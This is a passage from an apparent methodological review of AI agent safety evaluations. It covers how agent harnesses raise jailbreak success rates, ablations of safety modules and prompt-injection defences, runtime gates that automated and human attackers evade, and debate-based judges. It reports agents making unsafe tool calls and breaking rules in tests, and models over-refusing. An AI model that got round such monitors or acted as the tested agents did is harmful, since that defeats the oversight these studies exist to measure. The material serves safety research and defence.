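| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

For GPT-5.2, ΔASR is 18 points with ChemToolAgent, 22 with Biomni, 70 with DrugAgent and zero with STELLA. GPT-6-Luna's ASR hardly changes in any harness. Testing the bare model therefore doesn't predict how the agent will behave, and results for a harness with one model don't predict much about the same harness with another model.

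With 50 requests, a measured rate of 24% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 36%. The increases for GPT-5.2 are still too large to attribute to chance. ChemToolAgent gave harmful answers to ten requests and the bare model to one. If the harness made no difference, a split that uneven would occur at most about 1% of the time. But CACTUS's increase from 2% to 4% is a difference of only one request.

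A harness usually calls the model several times per request, which might give it more chances to give a harmful answer. This is unlikely to explain the result for GPT-5.2. The bare model gave two harmful answers in 150 attempts, both to the same request, and 147 safe answers to the other 49 requests. Even if it complied with those 49 requests 2% of the time, about the highest rate consistent with 147 safe answers, it would need about 60 attempts at each one to match DrugAgent's 72%. DrugAgent had three runs, so each run would have to contain about 20 independent chances to comply. Lee and colleagues could have settled the question by giving the bare model the same number of calls, but they did not.

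They also tried two adversarial rewordings and an automated attack that adapts to the target's answers. The adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests against bare GPT-5.5 and on 38–60% against the same model in the five harnesses. But attackers can choose their method, and one of the rewordings worked on 26% of requests against the bare model. Comparing the most successful attack on each version gives 26% for the bare model and 60% for the worst harnesses, an increase of 34 points instead of the 58 found with the adaptive attack alone.

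The difference in attack success rate (ΔASR) between the agent and the bare model shows whether the harness made matters worse, but not whether the agent is safe enough to release. Under the adaptive attack, DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 had a ΔASR of only 2 points, yet the attack succeeded 58% of the time with the harness and 56% without it. A developer needs the absolute rate to decide whether to release the agent, and the baseline to decide whether to look for the fault in the model or in the harness.

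### A safe result from a less capable agent

An attack succeeds only if the model is both willing and able to help. GPT-6-Luna's attack success rate was 4% both with and without the DrugAgent harness, but a keyword search found explicit refusals in 46% of the bare model's answers and only 9% of DrugAgent's. The harness may have made the model worse at chemistry, which could explain why fewer refusals did not lead to more successful attacks.

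Lee and colleagues gave the systems 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DrugAgent lowered GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 28%, GPT-5.5's from 88% to 78% and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 78% to 48%. GPT-6-Luna scored 54% in DrugAgent, but they had no score for the model without the harness and acknowledge that the 54% cannot show the harness's effect.

Guessing the missing baseline from other models' results would be risky. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered study, compared three harnesses on a test of general assistant tasks. The choice of harness alone changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points, and the size of the effect varied from model to model.

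### Why the component tests settle little

If a harness raises the attack success rate, some part of it must cause the increase, such as its instructions, tools, memory or repeated calls. Lee and colleagues switched off parts of STELLA and Biomni and repeated the adaptive attack.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
| STELLA without external tools | 52% | 28% |
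| STELLA without memory | 56% | 34% |
| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
| Biomni without tools | 60% | 22% |

Disabling Biomni's tools lowered GPT-6-Luna's rate from 28% to 22%. Lee and colleagues warn against attributing 6 of the 26 points that the harness adds to the tools, because the parts of a harness depend on one another. STELLA, for example, keeps its code interpreter when its external tools are disabled because it needs the interpreter to produce its final answer. Removing a part can break the workflow, and rewriting the instructions to work around the gap introduces another change. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the results as exploratory comparisons of configurations, not as the effects of components.

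The 6-point difference is also too small to support that reading, since it amounts to three requests out of 50. Even if the two versions of Biomni gave different results on only those three requests, all three would differ in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues ran the attack once per configuration because of its cost, so nobody knows how much the rate varies between runs. With GPT-5.5, disabling the same tools raised the rate by 4 points.

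The cause would be hard to identify with leave-one-out ablations even if the test included many more requests. If the system instructions and the tools could each weaken the model's refusals alone, removing either would change little. The table shows that Biomni's tools are not necessary for most of the increase, because the agent without them still complied with 22% of requests. An add-one-in comparison, which gives the bare model one component at a time, would be a better next step. Giving it only the harness's system instructions would also avoid the broken workflows, because this requires no working tools or memory.

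### Comparing chat with tool use

Tools are the part of a harness that lets a model do harm directly. Several researchers have compared the same model with and without tools, but the version without them is hard to test fairly.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, asked Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B to transfer money under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000. With a transfer tool, the models broke or tried to break the rule in up to 85% of cases. Without the tool, they could not make transfers, so this rate was zero by design. Yu and colleagues could only check whether the chat version's advice broke the rule. Llama's never did, but Mistral's did in 18% of the emergency scenarios, the same as its violation rate with tools in those scenarios. A fairer baseline would have the chat version write out the transfer it would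 make and apply the same rule to the amount.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model that refuses a request in chat makes an unsafe tool call when given the matching request with tools. Counting only refused requests prevents a model that rarely refuses from distorting the comparison. The share ranged from 10% to 52% across five open models in a minimal harness with no memory or planning. Command R 7B had the lowest share, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its share was low because it rarely called tools, much as DrugAgent's good score may have come from poor chemistry.

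This design still changes the wording of the requests as well as the tools, because the chat requests don't mention tools and the matching requests name specific ones. A model that refuses once may also comply on a second try, with or without tools. Repeating the chat requests would show how many of the refusals were stable.

### Following one ingredient through a harness

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how to trace an effect to a particular component. It tested six models on questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusal, first directly and then through three harnesses. Two of the harnesses, one with simple tools and one with a critic that reviews each answer, lowered the pooled safety score by only 0.8 points each. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines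 the answers. This harness lowered the score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

Gringras logged the input to each call and found that the separate calls almost never included the multiple-choice options; only the final call did. Gringras then tested a version of the harness that restored the options to every call. Out of 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 189 safely when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, recovering about 91% of the loss. The recovery was 40–66% for three other models and zero for Llama 4. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from a change in the question the model had to answer. The restored version also instructed the model to consider the options in each call, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of including them.

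Two controls tested other explanations for the lower scores. Asking for extended reasoning without splitting the question changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions, so longer reasoning wasn't the cause. For the second control, Gringras matched the budget by building three chains of four calls each that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest chain changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points in every model, while the strictest lowered it by 2 to 22 points, so the drop came from the instructions rather than the number of calls. Most of the strictest chain's added errors came from models saying the passage didn't contain the answer when it did.

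Averages can hide large effects on individual models. Map-reduce changed the pooled score for resisting flattery by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

Agents that look up documents need similar controls. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) points out that switching retrieval on cannot show where a failure comes from, because a single run determines the search query, the source and the content together. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) separates some of these factors by comparing no documents, random documents, documents on the topic and documents with the exact answer. The random documents serve as a placebo, which is useful because *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that even one retrieved document changed safety behaviour considerably, and that much more accurate retrieval did not prevent the damage.

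### Earlier turns in the conversation

An agent in use has often completed other tasks before a harmful request arrives, whereas most safety tests put the harmful request first. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested whether the earlier tasks affect the agent's safety. They wrote 400 harmful requests for simulated settings such as a bank account or an email inbox, and had the agent complete between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks before each one. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether the agent had done or tried to do anything harmful.

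All seven open models were safer after 20 ordinary tasks unrelated to safety than at the start. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely 5.7% of the time on the first turn and 57.8% after the 20 tasks. Gemma-4-26B, the safest model at the start, went from 82.9% to 91.8%.

A conversation history contains the user's requests and the agent's responses, and it makes the input longer. Sun and colleagues separated these factors by replacing only the responses, then only the requests, then both. The table shows the average change in the safety rate between 0 and 20 earlier tasks, the lowest and highest changes among the seven models, and the average change on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use.

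| Earlier requests | Earlier responses | Change in safety (points) | Range across models | Change in tool use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | +25.0 | +8.9 to +52.1 | +0.8 |
| Real | Short agreement | +33.9 | +7.2 to +85.2 | −13.2 |
| Real | Random text | +37.1 | +10.9 to +86.3 | −10.9 |
| Real | Empty | +24.1 | +5.7 to +51.4 | −3.9 |
| Random text | Real | +16.4 | +2.0 to +54.5 | Not tested |
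| Empty | Real | +14.6 | −0.4 to +36.5 | Not tested |
| Random text | Random text | +15.0 | −6.3 to +64.7 | Not tested |
| Empty | Empty | +6.7 | −9.8 to +32.8 | Not tested |

Each condition rules something out:

- **Short agreement:** the agent doesn't need to have done the earlier tasks. A history of saying "Sure, I can help" to everything doesn't make it more willing to do harm either.
- **Random responses:** the earlier responses don't have to make sense.
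- **Empty responses:** the history needs no response text at all, since the average gain is almost the same as with real responses.
- **Random requests:** real requests are not the whole explanation, because about two-thirds of the average gain remains without them.
- **Empty requests:** the agent's own responses produce some of the gain even with no request text.
- **Random text on both sides:** meaningful content is not necessary for some gain, so part of the effect comes from the mere presence of earlier text.
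- **Empty on both sides:** the bare structure of a conversation explains little on average, and it made both Qwen3 models less safe.

Four of the rows form a factorial design, with real or empty requests and real or empty responses. Starting from an empty history, adding the requests gains 17.4 points and adding the responses gains 7.9. Starting from the full history, removing the requests loses 10.5 points and removing the responses loses only 0.9. The requests have the larger effect from either baseline, which supports Sun and colleagues' conclusion that they are the main cause. The interaction is about −7 points, so their effects partly overlap. A leave-one-out test alone would have made the responses look useless.

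The conclusion doesn't hold for every model. For Llama-3.3-70B, replacing the real requests with random text cut the gain from 38.3 points to 2.0. But for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a history of only random text improved safety more than real tasks did. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks activate a more cautious "agent persona", but the results for these two models are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

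Short agreements and random responses gave the largest safety gains, but they also made the models worse at ordinary tool use (last column of the table). Llama-3.1-8B's API-Bank score fell from 79% to 50% after 20 short agreements, apparently because the history taught it to answer in plain text instead of calling tools. Some of the extra safety in those rows is probably due to inactivity, since an agent that stops acting also stops doing harm. Tool use held up with real responses, so inactivity is an unlikely explanation for the original effect.

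After 20 real tasks, safety scores also rose on two existing tests, by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 on Agent Safety Bench. Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it interacts with users. They tested only open models, so it is unknown whether this would help the leading proprietary ones.

Earlier turns can also change how well a safety prompt seems to work. Sun and colleagues added two sentences to the system prompt that told the agent to put user safety first and refuse harmful requests. On the first turn, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate by 9 percentage points, from 5.7% to 14.8%. After 20 tasks, it raised the rate by 30 points, from 57.8% to 87.4%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt raised the rate by 37 points on the first turn but only 26 after 20 tasks. A developer who tests a safety prompt only at the start of a conversation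 could underestimate or overestimate its effect in later turns.

A longer history can make an agent more or less likely to refuse harmful tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded AgentHarm tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler, placed before or after the task. The filler was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on the topic or descriptions of other tasks. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell steeply from about 80%. Both models also got much worse at harmless tasks, and Grok's score on them dropped to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the extra refusals. Testing harmless tasks with the same filler helps to distinguish an agent that has become more cautious from one that can no longer do the work.

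## Agents with several safety modules

Developers often give an agent several safety modules, each meant to catch dangers that the others miss. To measure what each one contributes, they commonly start with an agent that has none, add the modules one at a time and test the agent after each addition. The gain from each module depends on which modules are already in place, so the gains are not necessarily a fair division of the credit, even though they add up to the total improvement.

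### One module at a time

*SafeMind* (2025) reports such a sequence for agents that control robots. The agent receives an instruction and a picture of its surroundings. GPT-4o first acts as a planner, which writes a plan, and then as an executor, which turns the plan into actions such as "open" or "pour". Three modules watch over this process:

- The Task-Safe module searches a collection of 300 safety rules for those relevant to the instruction and passes them to the planner.
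- The Plan-Safe module searches the same collection again, this time using each planned step together with each thing visible in the scene.
- The Action-Safe module checks the finished list of actions and sends it back for correction if it breaks a rule.

The test has four types of task. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring hot water near a dog. Others are dangerous only because of the surroundings, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. A third type lists steps in an unsafe order, and a fourth states a requirement, such as pouring in the oil within two steps of switching on the stove. The table gives the safety rate, the percentage of tasks in which the agent broke no safety constraint.

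| | Risky instruction | Risky surroundings | Unsafe order | Stated requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and executor | 18.6 | 37.2 | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| + Task-Safe | 42.4 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 77.8 |
| + Plan-Safe | 56.9 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| + Action-Safe | 58.1 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 92.5 |

On risky instructions, adding the Task-Safe module to an agent with no other safety modules gains 23.8 points, which is an add-one-in result. Adding Plan-Safe to an agent that has Task-Safe but not Action-Safe gains 14.5 points, which is neither an add-one-in nor a leave-one-out result. Adding Action-Safe to an agent that has both other modules gains 1.2 points, which is a leave-one-out result. Because the agent had different modules in place each time, ranking the modules by these gains favours whichever was added first.

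*SafeMind* gives a reason to expect overlap between its modules. The first two modules use the same search, so either can find a rule that helps with the other's dangers. If the user asks for a heavy vase to go on a table where a cat is lying, the Task-Safe module may find a general rule about placing heavy objects where they can't fall. The planner then looks for a more stable spot and avoids the cat without having detected it.

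The test did not include a version with only the Plan-Safe module. If that version had raised the rate on risky instructions to 50% (an invented figure), adding Plan-Safe first would credit it with 31.4 points and leave 6.9 for the Task-Safe module, reversing their ranking.

The order in which modules are added probably matters much less for stated requirements. Agents fail these tasks mostly by missing time limits, and the rule collection contains none. The two modules that search it add only 0.9 points between them, so the Action-Safe module's gain can barely overlap with theirs. That gain, 14 points, would likely be similar wherever the module was added.

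### Order dependence in complete data

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested all eight combinations of three protections for systems of one or more agents. A local guard inspects what goes into and out of each agent, including its tool calls. A semantic check reads messages between agents for content that the owner's policy forbids, and fixed rules check the messages' format and route. The fixed rules had little effect. The other two protections stopped many of the same attacks on AgentLeak, a test of whether agents reveal sensitive information. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, the attack success rate was 23.1% with no protection, 10.2% with the local guard, 5.7% with the semantic check and 4.4% with both.

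The local guard therefore contributes 12.9 points if it is added first and 1.3 if it is added second, or 69% and 7% of the pair's total improvement. The semantic check contributes 17.4 points if added first and 5.8 if added second. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 7.1 points to the local guard and 11.6 to the semantic check.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *PACE*. One of their modules, path confinement, blocks a tool call when untrusted data could have influenced it. Another, effect verification, checks whether the user's request authorises what the call would do. In their tests on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads, either module alone lowered the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero. Adding the modules one at a time therefore credits the whole reduction to whichever is added first, while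 a leave-one-out ablation credits neither, because the remaining module still keeps the rate at zero.

The modules differ on a second measure, the agent's score on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, which was 76.8% with no protection, 64.6% with effect verification and only 13.6% with path confinement. Path confinement stopped the attacks largely by stopping the agent from working. With both modules the score was 65.2%, because effect verification can restore calls that path confinement has blocked. On PASB, a different set of attacks, effect verification lowered the success rate from 41.4% to zero, while path confinement lowered it only to 31.0%. A developer who could use only one module would choose effect verification, but could not have known to do so from the AgentDojo attack results alone.

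Modules can also depend on each other. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) reports a leave-one-out ablation of an agent's defences. Each removal added 96 to 97.5 percentage points to the success rate of the attack it was expected to let through. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, removing the governor, a module that enforces decisions, also raised the success rate of another attack from 0% to 97%, because a second module's protection depended on the governor. Crediting each of the two modules with the full 97 points would count the same protection twice.

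Adding a module can make an agent worse. *SafeMind*'s average safety rate rises with each added module, but this is known for only one order of adding them. Liu also tested general agent components on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding a self-check, memory and structured reasoning in turn to an agent with tools raised its score from 0.22 to 0.33, 0.38 and 0.42. Adding planning then lowered it to 0.24. With 100 questions, the small gains could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the final drop.

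### The missing versions of SafeMind

Three modules have eight possible combinations, and *SafeMind* tested four. Testing the complete agent without the Task-Safe module, and again without the Plan-Safe module, would complete the leave-one-out ablation. Testing the Plan-Safe and Action-Safe modules each alone would complete the add-one-in comparisons. All four tests together would make the design fully factorial.

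Running those four versions on every remaining task would take about 21,000 runs. Running each version on a random sample of 1,000 tasks would take 4,000, and the difference between any two versions would have a standard error of at most about 2.2 points. That sample would be large enough to detect overlap as large as in AgentLeak, but too small to establish whether the Action-Safe module's 1.2-point difference on risky instructions is real.

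The rule collection is also a component, but the sequence never separates it from the modules that search it. Another experiment in *SafeMind* partly separates them by changing the rules while keeping all three modules. The agent handled 58.6% of risky instructions safely when its 300 rules came from other risky-instruction tasks, but only 32.4% when they came from unsafe-order tasks. The topic of the rules therefore accounts for about 26 percentage points. Even with the less relevant rules, the agent did better than the plain planner and executor, which handled 18.6% safely, perhaps because some of the rules apply widely or because any talk of safety helps. A placebo collection, such as 300 tips on arranging furniture, would help distinguish these explanations.

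The rules also affect the comparison with other agents. *SafeMind*'s complete agent has an average safety rate of 71.9%. ReAct, an older design that alternates reasoning with action, was the safest of the five alternatives at 47.4%. But only *SafeMind*'s agent had the rules, which came from the same benchmark as the test tasks. ReAct with the same 300 rules would be a fairer baseline for the modules.

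### A verifier against two baselines

A module's value also depends on what a developer would use instead. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* that models recognised more than 98% of risky actions described in general terms, but behaved safely in at most 26% of the corresponding scenarios when acting as agents.

Tang and colleagues used this gap to design a safety module that checks each action before the agent takes it. The agent's model is first called as an abstractor, which describes the situation in general terms, because models judge risks better that way. The same model is then called as a verifier, which judges the proposed action. If the verifier finds a risk, it sends back a criticism and the agent proposes another action.

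The verifier system was tested on 328 scenarios with simulated tools. An agent passed a scenario if a judge model gave its actions the highest safety score. The baselines were an agent with no safety measures and one with a detailed safety prompt. The table gives pass rates in percent and the verifier system's gain over each baseline in percentage points.

| | No intervention | Safety prompt | Verifier system | Gain over no intervention | Gain over prompt |
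|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.6 | 50.0 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.1 | 53.6 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4 | 18.6 | 49.1 | 70.1 | 51.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.3 | 42.1 | 64.6 | 53.3 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 62.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9 | 16.5 | 45.4 | 40.5 | 28.9 |

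The verifier system gains 63.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 62.5 for DeepSeek-R1 over no intervention, so it looks equally valuable for both models by that comparison. Its gain over the prompt is 44.8 points for GPT-4o-mini but only 8.9 for DeepSeek-R1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 16 points for the latter. A developer using GPT-4o-mini therefore has a strong reason to pay for the extra calls, while with DeepSeek-R1 a prompt gives 86% of the improvement at almost no cost.

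The average gain across the eight models is 55.3 points over no intervention and 24.0 points over the prompt. Tang and colleagues report the second average as 28.2 points, which doesn't match their table.

The table doesn't show whether the agent with the verifier also had the safety prompt. If it did, the gain over the prompt alone is what the verifier system adds to the prompt. If it didn't, the table compares two alternatives, and using both might work better than either. A factorial design would measure the effect of each alone and of both together.

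Neither baseline has a matched budget. The verifier system gives the agent another attempt whenever the verifier rejects an action, and a second attempt might be safer even without useful criticism. To test this, researchers could ask the prompted agent to reconsider its action once, without telling it what is wrong. This would take little compute, because Tang and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini that most of the safety gain comes from the first round of criticism. Systems in which models debate an answer need a similar control.

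Helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.79 with the prompt to 1.12 with the verifier system for GPT-4o-mini, and barely changed for DeepSeek-R1, from 1.47 to 1.40. This suggests that the verifier didn't make the agents safer simply by preventing them from doing anything. But the scores come from the same 328 scenarios, which Tang and colleagues selected because agents had behaved dangerously in them, so they don't show how often the verifier would interfere with ordinary work.

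### Averages that hide a module

Combining results into one score can hide a module's importance. In *SafeMind*, the average safety rate, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, rises from 41.0% to 57.6%, 68.0% and 71.9% as the modules are added. The Action-Safe module adds only 3.9 points, although it accounts for nearly all the improvement on stated requirements, because those tasks make up just 22% of the test. It would add closer to 14 points for a kitchen robot that mostly receives timed instructions.

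Kachuee and colleagues' overall results have the same problem. Across their six tests, the local guard alone lowers the attack success rate from 27.1% to 7.8%, and the semantic check alone lowers it only to 21.7%. But on ACIArena, where attacks spread from agent to agent, the local guard has almost no effect (24.0% to 23.8%), while the semantic check halves the rate to 12.0%. The local guard does better overall because more than half of the attacks come from two tests of single agents.

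An average over different qualities can hide even more than an average over tasks. Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, studied a system that warns tired or distracted drivers. Software classifies the driver's emotion and behaviour, the traffic and the car's movement, and a language model then writes a message of at most 15 words. The total score is the plain average of five subscores, each from 0 to 1:

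- how well the tone matches the risk
- how well the message fits the situation
- how short it is
- how little information the driver must absorb
- how acceptable the wording is

Inoshita removed two components that give the model some history. One counts how many of the last five observations were risky, and the other records how often the driver has been drowsy, angry or on the phone. Removing both lowered the subscore for fitting the situation from 0.730 to 0.682. The total score stayed between 0.770 and 0.774 in every version.

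The total fell so little partly because it averages five subscores. A fall of 0.048 in one of them lowers the total by less than 0.010. But the total fell by at most 0.004, so the other subscores must have risen overall. Inoshita attributes this to models writing slightly longer messages when they have more context, which lowers their brevity scores. Removing the history makes the messages less relevant but shorter, and the gain in brevity offsets much of the loss in relevance when the subscores are averaged.

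The total also ranks whole systems oddly. Fixed templates, chosen at random for each level of risk, scored 0.795, higher than the full system's 0.774, mainly because they are always short and simple. In a separate check of the score, sentences unrelated to the driving situation received 0.677, higher than the 0.653 for GPT-5-mini's messages, which were too long. The unrelated sentences are a useful placebo control for the score because they show that a message can earn most of the available points without helping the driver.

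The two history components have nearly additive effects on the relevance subscore. Removing only the count from the full system lowers the subscore by 0.027, to 0.703, and removing only the record lowers it by 0.028, to 0.702. Adding either one to the version with neither raises it by 0.020 or 0.021. The order in which the components are added or removed therefore hardly affects how much credit each gets, but it's less clear what they are being credited for.

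Inoshita joined unrelated driving clips to imitate one long drive, so each driver's "history" consists of other drivers' behaviour. The model that scored relevance was also given only the current situation and the message, so its scores couldn't reflect how well a message used the history. The extra text alone may have led to more specific messages. Giving the system a randomly shuffled history would show whether the history's content matters.

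### A factorial test with a sham module

Ludvig describes a fuller design in *Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI*. It tests a gate, a module that screens an autonomous system's behaviour while the system runs. The experiment combined three types of gate with two settings for the generator that tempts the system to misbehave and two states of the system's ledger, giving 12 conditions. There were 9,100 trials, about 760 per condition.

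Comparing the system with and without the gate would take about 1,500 trials, with the number per condition unchanged. The other 7,600 trials show whether the gate's effect changes with the source of temptation, the ledger or the type of gate. Ludvig later added a sham gate as a placebo control for the presence of a gate, which increased the design to 16 conditions and 11,700 trials.

The type of gate had by far the largest effect of the factors Ludvig varied, with a partial eta-squared of 0.924. That figure depends on what else was in the experiment, which did not include a rival protection such as a safety prompt that might have worked just as well.

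A gate can also look effective if the tests contain the words it detects. Ludvig checked for this with 500 paraphrased temptations. Among those with no trigger words, the gate detected 88.4% by their meaning, while a simple keyword filter detected none.

Deliberate attacks were much more successful. An automated search for text that defeats the gate evaded it 94% of the time, human testers 51.3%, and a language model that adapted its attempts 46%. The factorial trials did not include these attacks, so the large effect the gate had in those trials can't be assumed to hold against them. Measuring the gate's contribution against a determined attacker would require running the real and sham gates on the same attacks.

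## Debate between models: the argument, the policy text or the extra computation

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, because AI systems may come to know more than the people who supervise them. A supervisor who can't find the flaw in one model's answer may still recognise it once a second, equally capable model points it out. They hoped that telling the truth would then be the best way to win. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the wider problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

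Developers also use debate to get more accurate answers from models of equal ability. In either case, a debate gives the judge several things besides opposing arguments, and each needs its own control.

| What a debate may add | Baseline that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Opposing arguments | Equally many arguments from models that cooperate or take the same side |
| More samples | A majority vote over equally many independent answers |
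| More text | Arguments of the same length about an unrelated problem |
| More information | A judge who reads the debaters' documents directly |

A comparison between a debate and one model's first answer credits the debate with all four.

### CourtGuard and its static baseline

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to decide whether a model's response to a user is harmful. The system searches a collection of policy documents for the three passages most similar to the request and response. An attacker then argues that the response is dangerous and a defender argues that it is acceptable, with two turns each. A judge reads the debate and the passages and gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for policy violations and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and 2 or 3 means safe. The same model plays all three roles, and each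 verdict takes five calls.

The ablation compares a "static" baseline with two versions of CourtGuard. One version has only the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and the other also has OpenAI's usage policies. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of labelled responses, with GPT-OSS-20B or Llama-3-70B playing the roles.

| | GPT-OSS: JailJudge | GPT-OSS: WildGuard | GPT-OSS: HarmBench | Llama: JailJudge | Llama: WildGuard | Llama: HarmBench |
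|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | 81.7 | 86.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 81.9 |
| MLCommons policy, two rounds | 84.0 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| Both policies, two rounds | 88.7 | 87.6 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.7 |
| Both policies, one round | 89.3 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 |

Suleymanov and colleagues present this baseline as a way to separate the effect of the policies from that of the multi-agent design. It still includes a debate, although the word "static" suggests a single judge. Their appendix describes it as CourtGuard with retrieval switched off and prints the prompts for its attacker, defender and judge, including a slot in the judge's prompt for the full debate transcript. Since every row of the table includes a debate, none of the differences between rows measures the value of debating.

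The ablation does measure the value of the policy text. Adding OpenAI's policies to the MLCommons policy raised accuracy on JailJudge by 4.7 points with each model, or 14 of 300 responses. Accuracy also rose in the other four comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points, so the extra policy text probably helps. The evidence that the MLCommons policy helps on its own is weaker. Compared with no policy, it changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +2.3 points, and lowered it in two of the three tests with Llama.

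The static baseline also uses a different scoring rule. Its judge scores only practical danger, and a response must score 3 to count as unsafe. A response that scores 2 for practical danger is therefore borderline in the baseline, but it counts as unsafe in the full system if it scores 3 for policy violations. This difference could explain some of the gap between the baseline and the full system. It doesn't affect the 4.7-point gain, because both versions in that comparison use the same two scores.

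The last two rows show that the second round of debate lowered accuracy by up to 2.1 points with GPT-OSS and raised it by 1.2 to 2.4 points with Llama. These changes are small for tests of 210 to 445 responses, and the models sampled their replies at random.

### Policies without the debate

On the main benchmarks, no condition gives the same model the policies without the debate. The single judges and groups of judges have no policy text. The table pools eight benchmarks with 1,785 responses in total.

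| | Model calls | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge that reasons first, no policies | 1 | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| Three judges that vote, no policies | 3 | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| CourtGuard with the MLCommons policy | 5 | 81.0% | 80.6% |
| CourtGuard with both policies | 5 | 85.5% | 85.5% |

With Llama, three voting judges did as well as the full CourtGuard, and a single judge was half a point behind. With GPT-OSS, CourtGuard beat the vote by 1.2 points. When CourtGuard had only the MLCommons policy, it did worse than a single judge with no policy. The judges' prompts also differ, so the table can't show how much the debate helps or hurts, but it does make a large benefit unlikely.

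The closest these benchmarks come to testing the policy without a debate is the result for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a relative of GPT-OSS-20B that OpenAI built to apply written policies. It classified 1,447 responses correctly in a single call with an MLCommons policy in its prompt. CourtGuard classified 1,445 correctly with GPT-OSS-20B and the MLCommons policy. The debate may have made up for GPT-OSS-20B's lack of special training, or the model might have done equally well by reading the policy once.

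A smaller experiment did include that condition. Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and had CourtGuard classify 100 edits, half of them vandalism. They describe the comparison model in the main text as the base GPT-OSS-20B, but its prompt, given in the appendix, contained the core of the vandalism policy. This single judge got 86 edits right and CourtGuard got 90. Even if the two disagreed on only four edits, the same system would be right on all four by chance one time in eight. CourtGuard also called the model four times, including once to summarise the edit, and used passages chosen for that edit. The safeguard model got 90 right with one call and the same prompt as the single judge.

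A better test would give a single judge the retrieved passages and both scores, and have five such judges vote to match the compute budget. Comparing the results with those of the existing versions would show whether the policies are useful without a debate.

### Debate against a majority vote

Du and colleagues reported that copies of ChatGPT solved more mathematics problems after reading one another's answers and revising their own. In the classic test of whether extra computation explained this gain, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on all 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test, where Du and colleagues had used 100. They also took majority votes over independent answers, a method called self-consistency. The table gives accuracy in percent.

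| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate between three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 (single answer) | |
| 3 | 82.5 | |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

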